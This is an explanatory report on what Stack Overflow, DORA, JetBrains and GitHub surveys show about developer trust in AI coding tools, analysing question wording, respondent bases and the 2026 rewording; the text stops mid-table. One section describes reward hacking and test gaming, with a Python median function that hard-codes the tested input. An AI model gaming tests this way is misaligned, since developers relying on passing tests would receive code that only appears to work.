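# What industry surveys show about developer trust in AI coding tools

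## What do these surveys ask when they ask about trust?

AI coding tools are programs that write, explain or change computer code at a developer's request. The simplest tools complete a line as the developer types, chat assistants answer questions and draft functions, and agents edit many files and run commands on their own. Since 2023, several companies that sell products to developers have surveyed them about whether they use such tools and what they think of the results. The best-known finding comes from Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), which reported that more respondents than the year before used or planned to use AI tools, and that more distrusted the tools' accuracy. The significance of that finding depends on who answered and how the questions were worded.

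### Who runs the surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has run a yearly survey since 2011 and added questions about AI in 2023. Anyone can take part, and the company promotes the survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). For the 2025 survey, the company kept 49,009 responses from 177 countries and left out about 15,000 more (Stack Overflow, 2025).

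DORA is a research programme at Google that studies how organisations build and run software. The jobs listed in its *Survey Questions* (2025) include product managers, sales professionals and students as well as programmers. Google also sells a coding assistant, Gemini Code Assist.

JetBrains makes code editors and sells AI features for them. Its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) reports results from 24,534 developers, after the company removed suspicious responses such as questionnaires completed too fast. JetBrains also weighted the answers, counting some respondents more than others to correct the mix of countries, jobs, programming languages and JetBrains customers. The *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) still says that JetBrains customers may have been more likely to respond.

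GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code and sells the assistant Copilot. For its *Survey* (2024), GitHub recruited 2,000 people on enterprise software teams, 500 each in the United States, Brazil, India and Germany. It asked whether they had ever used AI coding tools, but not how often, and it published figures on perceived code quality rather than on trust.

All four sponsors have something to sell, but their interests differ. Google, JetBrains and GitHub gain if developers feel confident in AI tools. Stack Overflow gains, at least in part, if developers feel they still need a human-checked source of knowledge. Its marketing page *Your developers need smarter AI tools* (2024) repeats the survey's trust figures to prospective customers. In McKinsey's interview *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, cites the same survey as evidence that adoption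 has outpaced confidence. None of this shows that anyone slanted a questionnaire. Stack Overflow and JetBrains also publish individual respondents' anonymised answers, so outsiders can redo the calculations. The sponsors' interests probably have more influence on which result gets the headline than on the questionnaire itself.

### Waves, bases and scales

One year's round of a repeated survey is a *wave*. The *base* of a question is the group of respondents who received it, and every percentage for that question is a share of its base. A *self-selected sample* consists of people who chose to take part, rather than people a researcher drew at random from a known population. Nobody keeps a list of the world's software developers, so none of these companies can draw a random sample from one. Stack Overflow's volunteers lean toward heavy users of the site, who were more likely to notice the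 invitations, according to the methodology notes to its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024). Adding more volunteers of the same kind would not correct that.

Changing who is asked about trust can change the headline figure even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 developers answer a survey. Sixty use AI tools, and 30 of those trust them. Of the 40 who don't use them, 4 trust them. If the survey asks only users about trust, it reports 50% (30 of 60). If it asks all 100 developers the next year and their opinions are the same, it reports 34% (34 of 100), a drop of 16 percentage points.

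The group answering a survey can change from one question to the next. In the AI section of Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 60,907 people answered the question about use, 45,873 answered the one about how favourably they viewed the tools, and 37,302 answered the one about trust. The trust count is close to the number who said they currently used AI tools (61.8% of 60,907, or about 37,600), and the favourability count is close to the number who used them or planned to soon. So the 2024 trust figure seems to describe mostly current users. It would leave out most developers who had tried the tools, found them untrustworthy and given them up.

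A *response scale* is the set of answers a respondent can choose from. Stack Overflow's had five steps, from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with "neither trust nor distrust" in the middle, and its headline figure combines the two trusting answers. DORA's 2025 scale also has five steps, but they run from "not at all" to "a great deal", with no neutral answer and no way to express active distrust. A developer who would choose the middle answer for Stack Overflow has to choose something like "a little" or "somewhat" for DORA. Whoever writes the summary then decides whether that answer counts as trust, and percentages from the two scales can't be compared without such a decision.

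### What the trust question leaves open

The Stack Overflow question behind the headlines asks developers "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow. It doesn't specify a tool, a task or the stakes, though the same survey asks separately how well the tools handle complex tasks. One respondent may be thinking of autocompletion and another of an agent that has just rewritten forty files, and each gives a single answer for everything from a throwaway script to a payment system. Stack Overflow acknowledges in a later article, *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), that trust in AI tools "can be contextually nuanced".

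DORA words its question differently. Its 2025 survey asks, for the last three months, "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated ..." Quality covers more than accuracy, since code can give the right answer and still be unreadable. "Output at work" also covers more than code, since the same questionnaire lists calendar management, note taking and marketing campaigns among the things people might use AI for. The form for DORA's report on generative AI, also titled DORA's *Survey Questions*, asked only about AI-generated code.

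Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines long before coding assistants existed. The usual reference is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review prompted by accidents and failures with automated equipment. In one of its cases, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not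 fully determine it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

Lee and See also ask whether trust is appropriate. They use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. A survey that records trust without measuring the accuracy of respondents' tools can't measure calibration. A fall in stated trust could mean that developers who trusted the tools too much have learned better, which would be good news, or that the tools have improved while opinion lagged behind, which would be a problem. The percentage would look the same in either case. *Functional specificity* describes how finely a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. A developer might trust an assistant to write documentation but not to change the login code, and the general question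 records only one answer for both.

Software researchers often write about trust without defining it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,670 papers published in leading software research venues between 2022 and 2024. Of the 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three defined it and one referred to an established model. They mainly criticise studies, several with co-authors from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, that treat trust as the rate at which developers accept a tool's suggestions. Acceptance is a behaviour, and it may reflect time pressure or the ease of the task as much as any attitude.

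The industry surveys avoid that criticism because they ask about the attitude directly, but they do less well on the rest of the critique. Baltes and colleagues use a model by the management scholar Roger Mayer and co-authors, in which people decide whether someone deserves trust by judging their ability, benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they keep to principles one accepts). A question about accuracy mainly covers ability. Baltes and colleagues add that a questionnaire can never fully capture trust in Mayer's sense, because people risk nothing by filling one in. They also point out that what a developer trusts can shift. A developer may merge an assistant's code because the team's tests and reviewers will probably catch any mistake, which is trust in the tests and reviewers. It is not clear how that developer should answer Stack Overflow's question.

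Four things therefore need separate names:

- *Stated trust* is what a respondent says about trusting a tool's output.
- *Perceived accuracy* is how often the respondent thinks the output is correct.
- *Favourability* is the share of respondents who say they view using AI tools favourably or very favourably.
- *Reliance* is acting on the output, for example by merging it (adding it to the project's shared code) with little or no checking.

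One developer can score high on some of these measures and low on others. She may think her assistant is right nine times in ten but say she distrusts it because the tenth case could lose customers' money. She may still like it because it spares her dull typing, and merge its code without reading it. Stack Overflow's trust question combines belief about accuracy with stated trust by asking about trust in accuracy. DORA asks about reliance separately, but answers to "how much have you relied on AI at work?" are still self-reports.

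Respondents' stated trust may not come from their own use of the tools. In *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 developers and found that they judged AI coding tools partly by the experiences other people had posted online. The sample was small, and the participants already belonged to online developer communities. But Stack Overflow recruits its survey respondents from that kind of community too, so some of what its survey measures may be the community's shared opinion.

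### What happened when researchers tested the questions

Paradis, Murillo and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Google, reviewed published survey questions when they needed a questionnaire for an experiment on their own coding tools. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* lists the items they considered, from Stack Overflow, JetBrains, the hiring platform CoderPad and academic scales, and gives the reason for each decision. They rejected Stack Overflow's favourability question as "biased towards the positive" and unlikely to distinguish between their participants. Its wording, "How favorable is your stance", does lean positive even before the respondent sees the answers. They faulted a JetBrains question about how often people use particular AI features because developers might not know which features run on AI.

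The team viewed Stack Overflow's trust question more favorably because it asks respondents to judge trust in the development workflow, and picked it for testing. "How much do you trust" is arguably slanted the same way as "How favorable", although the answer options are balanced. The team also picked Google's internal version, which adds a three-month time limit.

To test the draft questions on background, AI use and attitudes, the team had eight Google engineers read each one aloud, put it into their own words and explain how they arrived at an answer. Some questions that other organisations had already published turned out to be vague or to ask two things at once, and the engineers struggled with them. Paradis and colleagues do not say which ones, so this is not evidence against the trust question. Eight engineers at one company are also a weak basis for judging a worldwide survey. The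 wording of the team's final surveys is more informative. Their accuracy questions are about a task the participant has just finished or a feature they have just used, such as "How accurate were the AI predictions in this task?", so participants have a specific piece of work to recall.

### Ordinary error and test gaming

A coding tool's wrong answer can be an ordinary error or the result of reward hacking. An *ordinary error* is a mistake in a real attempt at the task, caused by a lack of skill, context or a clear request. *Reward hacking* is when a model earns a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. In coding, the score can come from tests, which are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Developers use tests to check code, and AI companies also use them to score a model's code during training and to evaluate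 the model afterwards. *Test gaming* is reward hacking in which the model writes special cases for the tested inputs or alters the tests so that they pass.

Here are two attempts at a function that should return the median, the middle value of a list of numbers:

```python
# The only test: median([3, 1, 2]) must equal 2

def median(numbers):            # test gaming
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
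    return 0

def median(numbers):            # ordinary error
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Both functions pass the test, but both get the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 wrong. It is 2.5, and the first function returns 0 while the second returns 3. The first function computes nothing and only contains the answer to the test. The second sorts the list and takes the middle, which works for every list of odd length but misses the case of even length. The second function fits an answer option that Stack Overflow offers to developers who are frustrated with AI tools, "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" (the *"almost right" item*).

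Test gaming plausibly hurts trust more than ordinary error does. Developers cannot read every line with equal care, so they rely on passing tests, which are normally some evidence that the code works. Test gaming makes that evidence unreliable. Someone who finds the planted answer in the first function has reason to doubt the tool's other passing results, while someone who finds the forgotten case in the second has mainly learned to check lists of even length. In Mayer's terms, the forgotten case counts against the tool's ability, and the planted answer looks more like a failure of integrity, at least to a developer who would judge a human colleague that way.

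All of this assumes that the developer notices the fault. The *detection rate*, the share of faulty outputs that a user notices, could be low for test gaming because the code passes its tests. A developer who never looks inside the first function sees a finished task and a passed test, and may well trust the tool a little more as a result.

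## Did trust really fall in the Stack Overflow surveys from 2023 to 2025?

Trust probably did fall, but possibly by much less than the headline drop. The share of respondents who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but in 2025 Stack Overflow also began asking people who don't use AI tools. Trust among users may have barely changed, if all of those people are sceptics, or fallen by the full ten points, if they answered much as users did.

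### The published figures

The 2023 figures below come mainly from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), a blog post about that year's results. Wright (2023), in *Developers*, adds the neutral and distrusting shares. The 2024 column comes from Stack Overflow's published results for that year, and the 2025 column comes from the equivalent page, Stack Overflow (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
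| Highly or somewhat trust | 42% | 43.0% | 32.7% |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 31% | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| Somewhat or highly distrust | 27% | 30.4% | 45.7% |
| Favourable or very favourable | 77% | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| Use AI tools now | 44% | 61.8% | 78.5% |
| Use them or plan to soon | 70% | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| Responses to the whole survey | about 90,000 | about 65,400 | 49,009 |
| Who answered the trust question | users and people planning to use | users | users and non-users |

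The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow's 84% figure for AI use that year includes the 5.3% who only planned to start. Some news reports, including Shein (2025) in *Stack Overflow*, omitted that distinction.

Stack Overflow's 2025 page lists only four answers to the trust question, which add up to 78.4%, so the neutral share is calculated as the remaining 21.6%. These are respondents who chose a neutral answer, not non-users of AI tools who skipped the question, although the share of non-users is almost the same (21.5%). A copy of the individual answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, includes a fifth answer, "Neither trust nor distrust". The first two respondents in that copy both use AI tools and chose the neutral answer.

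Stack Overflow asked the same question, with the same five answers, in 2024 and 2025. One of the answers was neutral, and 26.6% of respondents chose it in 2024. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which compares the two years' results, attributes part of the decline among people learning to code to the neutral option, which it wrongly says was introduced in 2025.

### Why some headlines give 29% and others 33%

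Sources give two sets of figures for the decline. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the blog post announcing the results, reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%. ADTmag repeated those numbers, and Stack Overflow's chief executive gave roughly the same ones in an interview with McKinsey. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports a fall from 43% to 33%, which matches the published results.

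The lower pair of numbers matches the "somewhat trust" answer alone, which 40.3% of respondents chose in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025. The blog post seems to leave out the people who "highly trust" the tools, and to cut 29.6 down to 29 instead of rounding it up. This is an inference, because Stack Overflow does not explain the figures. Leaving out "highly trust" makes the level of trust look lower than it was, but it barely changes the size of the fall, which is 10.7 points for "somewhat trust" and 10.3 for both trusting answers together.

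The 2023 press release, Stack Overflow (2023), contains a larger discrepancy. Its title gives trust as 48%, but its text gives 42%. That year's blog post supports the 42%, reporting that 3% of respondents highly trust the tools and 39% somewhat trust them. The 48% may be a typo or a figure for some subgroup. Starting from 48% would make trust appear to fall steadily, to 43% and then 33%, when it was flat for a year before dropping.

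Stack Overflow's 2025 press release called the result an all-time low, but only three of the company's annual surveys had included a question about trust. The release also gives distrust in 2024 as 31%, although the shares for the two distrusting answers add up to 30.4%.

### Who answered the question in 2025

In 2024, the trust question had almost exactly as many answers as there were users of AI tools, so it seems that only users saw it. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, but only about 26,400 were users. So at least 6,800 of the roughly 7,200 non-users must have given an opinion on the tools' accuracy.

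Other parts of the 2025 questionnaire fit this reading. The question about frustrations with AI tools included an option for people who don't use them regularly, which 23.5% of respondents chose. Stack Overflow also added a similar option to the question about complex tasks. It would have had little need for these options if it had still been asking only users.

The change resembles the one in the previous section's invented survey of 100 developers. It is less clear, because nobody has published the non-users' answers separately, but the number of non-users limits how much of the fall they can explain.

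### How far trust among users could have fallen

The overall figure for 2025 is an average of two groups, weighted by their size:

32.7% = (78.5% × trust among users) + (21.5% × trust among non-users)

This treats the people who answered the trust question as having the same mix of users and non-users as those who answered the question about use, which is nearly exact. For any level of trust among non-users, the equation then gives the level among users:

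| Assumed trust among non-users in 2025 | Resulting trust among users in 2025 | Fall from 43.0% in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.7% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 38.9% | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 36.2% | 6.8 points |
| 32.7% (same as users) | 32.7% | 10.3 points |

Trust among users cannot have been higher than the 41.7% in the top row, which assumes that no non-users trusted the tools. It could have been lower than the bottom row shows, making the fall among users larger than ten points, but only if non-users trusted the tools more than users did, which seems unlikely.

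The estimate of distrust among users also depends on how non-users answered. If the two groups answered alike, 45.7% of users distrusted the tools in 2025. If 80% of non-users distrusted them, the figure for users was 36.3%, and if every non-user did, it was 30.8%, compared with 30.4% in 2024. In that most extreme case, users in 2025 would have split almost exactly as they did in 2024, with 42% trusting the tools, 28% neutral and 31% distrusting them.

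That extreme case is hard to believe, since it requires every non-user to distrust AI tools. About a quarter of the non-users said they planned to start using the tools soon, and others may not be allowed to. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28% of those asked agreed that strict company rules kept them from using AI agents. The question covered only agents, but the answers show that developers can have reasons for not using a tool that are unrelated to its accuracy.

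Non-users are also unlikely to have answered exactly as users did. Lack of trust is an obvious reason not to use a tool, and two later surveys found less trust among people who used AI less. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) combined four statements about AI into a trust index and compared it with intensity of use. Respondents who used AI more intensively tended to trust it more, although individuals varied a lot and the trend was not particularly strong. In a small survey that Stack Overflow reported in March 2026, 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users.

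We can't tell from either result how people who don't use AI at all would have answered in 2025, because even light users have decided that the tools are worth something. If non-users trusted the tools half as often as users did, the equation puts trust among users at 36.6%, a fall of about six points. That ratio is only an illustration, but even with quite a large difference between the two groups, more than half of the fall would remain.

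"Highly distrust" rose from 7.9% to 19.6%, which accounts for more than three quarters of the rise in distrust, while "highly trust" edged up from 2.7% to 3.1%. This suggests that the new respondents mattered, because adding a group with many firm opponents of AI would produce this pattern. If the share of users who highly distrust the tools did not change, about 62% of non-users must have chosen that answer. That share is high, but not absurd for people who mostly had no intention of ever using the tools. The totals also cannot rule out that users themselves became more distrustful, for instance after a year of fixing AI's mistakes.

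### The longer comparison, with 2023

The 2023 trust figures cover a different group again, which *Hype or not?* describes as people "using or planning to use AI tools". Planners made up more than a third of that group, since 26% of all respondents planned to use the tools and 44% already did. The apparent rise in trust from 42% in 2023 to 43% in 2024 therefore doesn't mean much. If planners were more doubtful than users, which seems likely, trust among users may already have been falling.

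The same arithmetic works for users and planners together in 2025, when they made up 83.8% of respondents. The other 16.2% neither used the tools nor planned to. If none of that 16.2% trusted the tools, then 39.0% of users and planners did, down from 42% in 2023. If all of the 16.2% distrusted the tools, then 35.2% of users and planners did too, up from 27% in 2023.

The comparison of 2025 with 2023 supports a firmer conclusion than the one with 2024. Among people who used AI tools or planned to, distrust rose by at least about eight points in two years, even on the assumption most favourable to the tools. Those who only planned to use them were a much smaller share of this group by 2025, about 6%, which should have raised trust if anything.

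This still doesn't show that individual developers changed their minds, because Stack Overflow does not track the same people from year to year. The share of respondents who neither used AI tools nor planned to fell from 30% in 2023 to 16% in 2025. Some people who would have refused the tools in 2023 had therefore probably started using them by 2025, perhaps because an employer expected it. If they still had doubts, average trust among users would fall even if early adopters trusted the tools as much as before.

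The same thing could have happened between 2024 and 2025, when the share of users grew from 62% to 79%. Newcomers would then make up about a fifth of the 2025 users. If the other four fifths trusted the tools at the old rate of 43%, and non-users did not trust them at all, trust of 37% among newcomers would be enough to produce the 41.7% in the top row of the table. The average falls whether existing users lose confidence or sceptics start using the tools.

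### Favourability

As with the trust question, a different group answered the favourability question in 2025, which could explain almost all of the fall from 72% to 60%. In 2024, only people who used AI tools or planned to seem to have answered it. In 2025 it had 33,412 answers, nearly as many as the question about use, which people with no plans to use AI also answered. If none of those people viewed AI favourably, the share among users and planners was 59.7/83.8, or 71.2%, against 71.9% the year before.

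Unfavourable views rose from 6.4% to 20.4% overall, but they could have become rarer among people who used AI tools or planned to. If everyone without plans to use AI held such a view, only 5.0% of the rest did. "Very unfavourable" answers rose from 1.2% to 9.6% in a year, while "very favourable" answers stayed close to 23%. It would be odd for the most hostile group to grow that much among people who had chosen to use the tools while the most enthusiastic group hardly shrank. The new respondents seem a better explanation for most of the increase.

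In its retrospective, Stack Overflow treats the change as a real cooling and reports that scepticism "quadrupled" among people learning to code, from 6.4% to 26.3%. In 2025, 19.5% of learners neither used AI tools nor planned to. If all of them were unfavourable, the unfavourable share among the other learners was 8.4%, which is still higher than 6.4% but far from four times as high.

Favourable views did fall among learners, though, from 72.2% to 52.8%. Whatever we assume about non-users, the 2025 figure for learners using or planning to use the tools can't be above 65.6%. For professional developers the equivalent limit is 71.7%, almost the same as 2024's 72.0%. The published totals therefore show a fall of more than six points among learners, but they don't establish more than a tiny fall among professionals.

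The earlier fall in favourability, from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, has had less attention. The 2023 blog post does not state who answered the favourability question. If it was users and planners, as with the trust question, the two figures describe the same kind of group, and the five-point fall is easier to accept as real than the twelve-point fall that followed.

### Professionals, learners and experienced developers

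The pattern is reversed for trust, which fell among professional developers who used AI tools but may not have fallen among learners who used them. Among professionals, trust fell from 41.6% to 32.3%, and 80.8% used the tools in 2025. Trust among professional users was therefore at most 40.0%, a fall of at least 1.6 points. Among learners, trust fell from 49.1% to 37.4%, but only 73.3% used the tools, so trust among those who did could have been as high as 51.0%.

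Stack Overflow also makes a point of the caution of experienced developers, and connects it with the need for people in accountable positions to check AI output. The differences in trust are small, and experienced developers were also less likely to use the tools:

| Work experience | Trust, 2025 | Distrust, 2025 | Use AI tools | Highest possible trust among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 34.1% | 43.2% | 85.1% | 40.1% |
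| 5–10 years | 33.1% | 45.8% | 83.1% | 39.8% |
| 10 years or more | 31.1% | 47.4% | 77.5% | 40.1% |

If only users trusted the tools, about 40% of users in each of the three groups did. The whole gap between junior and senior developers could then come from the larger number of seniors who don't use AI, and seniors who do use it may be no more cautious than juniors who use it.

### Complex tasks as a second check

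Both surveys also asked how well respondents' AI tools handled complex tasks. In 2024, 34.4% of professional developers rated them good or very good at this. In 2025, 29.1% did, which looks like another decline. But 15.3% chose an answer that was new that year, for people who didn't use AI for complex tasks or didn't know. Leaving those people out gives a fairer comparison:

| Professional developers who gave a rating | 2024 | 2025 |
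|---|---|---|
| Good or very good | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Neither good nor bad | 20.9% | 16.8% |
| Bad or very poor | 44.8% | 48.9% |

The positive share did not change. About four points moved from the neutral answer to the negative ones, and negative ratings became more severe, with "very poor" rising from 12.5% to 22.0%. The result is similar for all respondents together, with positive ratings going from 36.0% to 35.6% and negative ones from 43.2% to 47.6%.

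This correction isn't perfect. About 19% of professionals did not use AI tools, but only 15% chose the new answer, so at least several hundred non-users must have rated tools they had just said they didn't use. Some of the extra criticism could come from them. On the other hand, some who chose the new answer were probably users who had tried AI on hard problems and given up. In 2024 they might have chosen "bad", so leaving them out could make the 2025 figures look better than they should.

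Even so, the check suggests that opinion worsened modestly rather than collapsed. But a rating of ability is narrower than trust. A developer could think her tools handle complex work as well as they did last year and still trust them less, because she now gives them work where mistakes do more harm.

Stack Overflow's own commentary reverses the results on this question. It says that 35% of professionals in 2024 and 29% in 2025 believed AI tools struggled with complex tasks, but those are the shares who rated the tools good or very good. A reader who relied on the commentary would think opinion had improved.

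### A smaller and perhaps different sample

Fewer people took part each year. Our World in Data counts 67,237 professional developers who answered the question about use in 2023, the largest wave, and 26,004 in 2025. Even 26,000 answers are enough to keep random error small, but the people who stopped taking part may have differed from those who stayed. A developer who now asks an AI tool instead of visiting Stack Overflow is less likely to see the survey invitation, so the survey may have been losing some of the people who trust AI most. This would lower the trust figure even among users, and the limits above don't account for it.

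More respondents also skipped the AI questions. The share who answered the one about use fell from 93% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. It's hard to guess which way this skews the results, because people tired of hearing about AI might skip the section or be the most eager to complain in it.

A change in the mix of countries is a less convincing explanation for the fall. Trust varies widely by country. A Stack Overflow press release (2025) put it at 56% in India, 41% in Ukraine, 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. But if 1% of the sample came from Germany instead of India, the overall figure would drop by only about a third of a point, so a ten-point fall would take a shift of about 30% of the sample. Only 7.2% of respondents came from India in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), so more than a third would have had to come from there the year before.

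### What would settle it

The individual answers that Stack Overflow publishes would show what the non-users thought. The 2025 file has a column for AI use, `AISelect`, and one for trust, `AIAcc`. A few lines of Python are enough to compare them:

```python
import pandas as pd

answers = pd.read_csv("stack_overflow_2025.csv")
pd.crosstab(answers["AISelect"], answers["AIAcc"], normalize="index")
```

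The resulting table has a row for each level of use, from daily users to people with no plans to start, showing the share of that group that chose each answer about trust. Averaging the three rows for users, weighted by group size, would give a single figure to compare with 2024's 43.0%, instead of a range of 33% to 42%.

Nobody seems to have published that table. Our World in Data uses the individual survey answers, but only to calculate how many professionals use AI tools. The published totals are consistent with a ten-point fall in trust among developers who use AI, but establishing it would require a similar analysis of the individual answers about trust.

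## What happened when Stack Overflow reworded the question in 2026?

In its 2026 survey, Stack Overflow replaced the scale from trust to distrust with a list of conditions under which a developer might trust AI. The company announced that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI's output, up from 31% the year before. Most, and possibly all, of that rise comes from the new answer options and a change in who responded.

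### The new question

Stack Overflow (2026) published the results in October. The survey ran from 23 June to 5 August, according to Antipov (2026), in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab. It drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust:

| Do you trust the output of AI tools or agents? | Respondents | Share |
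|---|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

The new question drops the word "accuracy" and adds agents. Respondents might now consider both code that gives wrong results and agents that edit files nobody asked them to touch.

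Stack Overflow changed the answer options more than the question itself. The new options have no neutral point, and they mix how easily someone can check the output with how much depends on it. Respondents could choose only one option, although several may apply. For example, a developer who checks everything and also keeps AI away from important decisions fits at least two.

Because of this overlap, 6.6% is only a minimum for the share who would use AI output in an important decision. Some of the 48.0% presumably do so too, once they have checked it. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a post by the software training and consulting company Ardan Labs, contrasts this minimum with the 83% of respondents who use at least one AI tool.

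### Where the 87% comes from

Stack Overflow's 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it", three of which carry an explicit restriction. Counting fewer of them as trust gives very different results:

| Answers counted as trust in 2026 | Share | Apparent change from 32.7% in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% | down 26.1 points |
| Many tasks, with or without important decisions | 22.9% | down 9.8 points |
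| Many tasks, or when easy to verify | 71.0% | up 38.3 points |
| All four | 87.2% | up 54.5 points |

Someone could report another fall in trust by describing the second row as the share who trust AI for many tasks. That would be no more legitimate than the company's comparison, because the old scale doesn't show which answers in the new list should count as trust.

The 31% is also slightly off, since Stack Overflow published 32.7% for 2025. The number may come from the most experienced developers, 31.1% of whom trusted the tools, but that could be a coincidence. The company's 2026 summary also says that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks". But the answer those 48% chose mentions only verification, not risk, and 16.3% chose a separate answer, "low-risk work tasks only".

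A hypothetical developer holds the same views in both years. She uses an assistant for most of her work, finds a mistake in about one output in five, and reads everything before she merges it. In 2025 she chose "somewhat distrust" because she would never assume the output was accurate. In 2026 "not for most work tasks" does not fit, because she uses it for most tasks. The closest answer is "when I can easily verify it", so Stack Overflow now counts her among the 87%.

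Many people could be like her. In 2025, 26.1% of respondents somewhat distrusted the tools, 21.6% were neutral and 32.7% trusted them. If all of these people had accepted one of the four conditions, the new list would have produced 80.4% "trust" in 2025 without anyone changing their opinion. Only the 19.6% who highly distrusted the tools would have chosen "not for most work tasks". That assumption is generous, since some of those who somewhat distrusted the tools would surely have chosen the negative answer too. But the new options alone could still account for most of the increase.

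### Who answered it

The group that answered probably changed as well. Stack Overflow seems to have put the question mainly to people who use AI, although it labels the group "All Respondents". About 17% of respondents in 2026 used no AI tools, so if the 14,304 people who answered were a cross-section, they would include roughly 2,400 non-users. Only 74 people chose the answer that mentions not using AI. Even if those 74 and all 1,754 people who don't trust AI for most tasks were non-users, the total would be only 1,828.

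The alternative is that non-users saw the question and skipped it. Stack Overflow explains in the notes to its public collection of survey questions that if/then rules in a single file determine who sees each question, so a question can be shown only to users. The number of answers fits that explanation. If about 17,200 people had reached the AI questions, 83% of them would be about 14,300. For comparison, 16,664 people answered a question elsewhere in the survey about where they look for information.

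In 2025, by contrast, most non-users answered the trust question. A fairer starting point would therefore be trust among users that year, and Stack Overflow has published two of the figures needed to estimate it, in its March 2026 article on learning with AI. In the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users made up 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so these two groups account for 28.4 of the 32.7 percentage points:

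(47.1% × 49%) + (17.7% × 30%) = 28.4%

The remaining 4.3 points came from infrequent users and non-users, who together made up 35.2% of respondents. If those two groups trusted AI equally, about 12% of each did, and trust among all users was 38%. If no non-users trusted it, trust among users was 42%. The published totals alone allow a wider range, from 33% to 42%. The narrower range holds if non-users trusted AI no more than infrequent users did, and if Stack Overflow counted both trusting answers for daily and weekly users. In that case, trust among users fell by one to five points between 2024 and 2025, at most about half of the headline drop.

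Leaving out non-users could also explain the last few points of the rise to 87%. If 46% of non-users highly distrusted the tools in 2025, then 12.3% of users did, the same as the share who rejected AI for most tasks in 2026. The exact match isn't evidence, because the 46% is an assumption, but that much distrust is believable among people who mostly had no plans to use AI. The two surveys are therefore compatible with no change in users' opinions or with a real change in either direction.

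Stack Overflow also writes that 80% of respondents to its 2026 survey used AI for at least an hour a day, but it asked only the 10,926 people who use AI daily.

### Other changes between the two surveys

The sample shrank by 37%, from 49,009 responses to 30,903, while the questionnaire grew from 62 questions to 103. The share of respondents who answered the question about trust fell from 68% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. The likely removal of non-users explains part of that drop. Tiredness may explain some of the rest, and people who persist with a long survey could differ from those who give up.

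The mix of respondents may have changed too. The share who reported working in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Stack Overflow suggests that agents are helping people set up on their own, but the survey may also have reached more of these people than before. Solo developers have no colleagues to review their code, which could affect how they think about checking AI output.

The 2026 survey no longer asked whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to continue its series on professionals with people who create code as a primary part of their job. That definition could include a scientist who programs all day and exclude a lead developer who mostly reviews other people's work. The 2025 and 2026 figures for professional developers' trust would therefore describe different groups even if the trust question had stayed the same.

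The question about use used to ask about AI tools in "your development process". It now asks about AI tools or agents in "your role at work", and respondents tick the kinds of tool they use. Someone who only asks a chatbot occasional questions might have answered no to the old question but would tick "chat tools" on the new list, so the rise in use from 78.5% to 83% is also hard to interpret.

Stack Overflow's guidance suggests treating the trust question as a new one. In its notes on the survey's design, Stack Overflow says that "substantially different questions should receive a new ID" so that people can still interpret the older data. Five days before announcing the 2026 results, it also called direct comparisons "tricky" for a different question whose answer options had changed between 2024 and 2025.

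### Did users' attitudes improve on other measures?

Favourability looks easier to compare, because both surveys used a five-step scale with a separate answer for people who were unsure. The share with a favourable view rose from 59.7% to 62.0%:

| View of using AI tools | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 22.9% | 31.6% |
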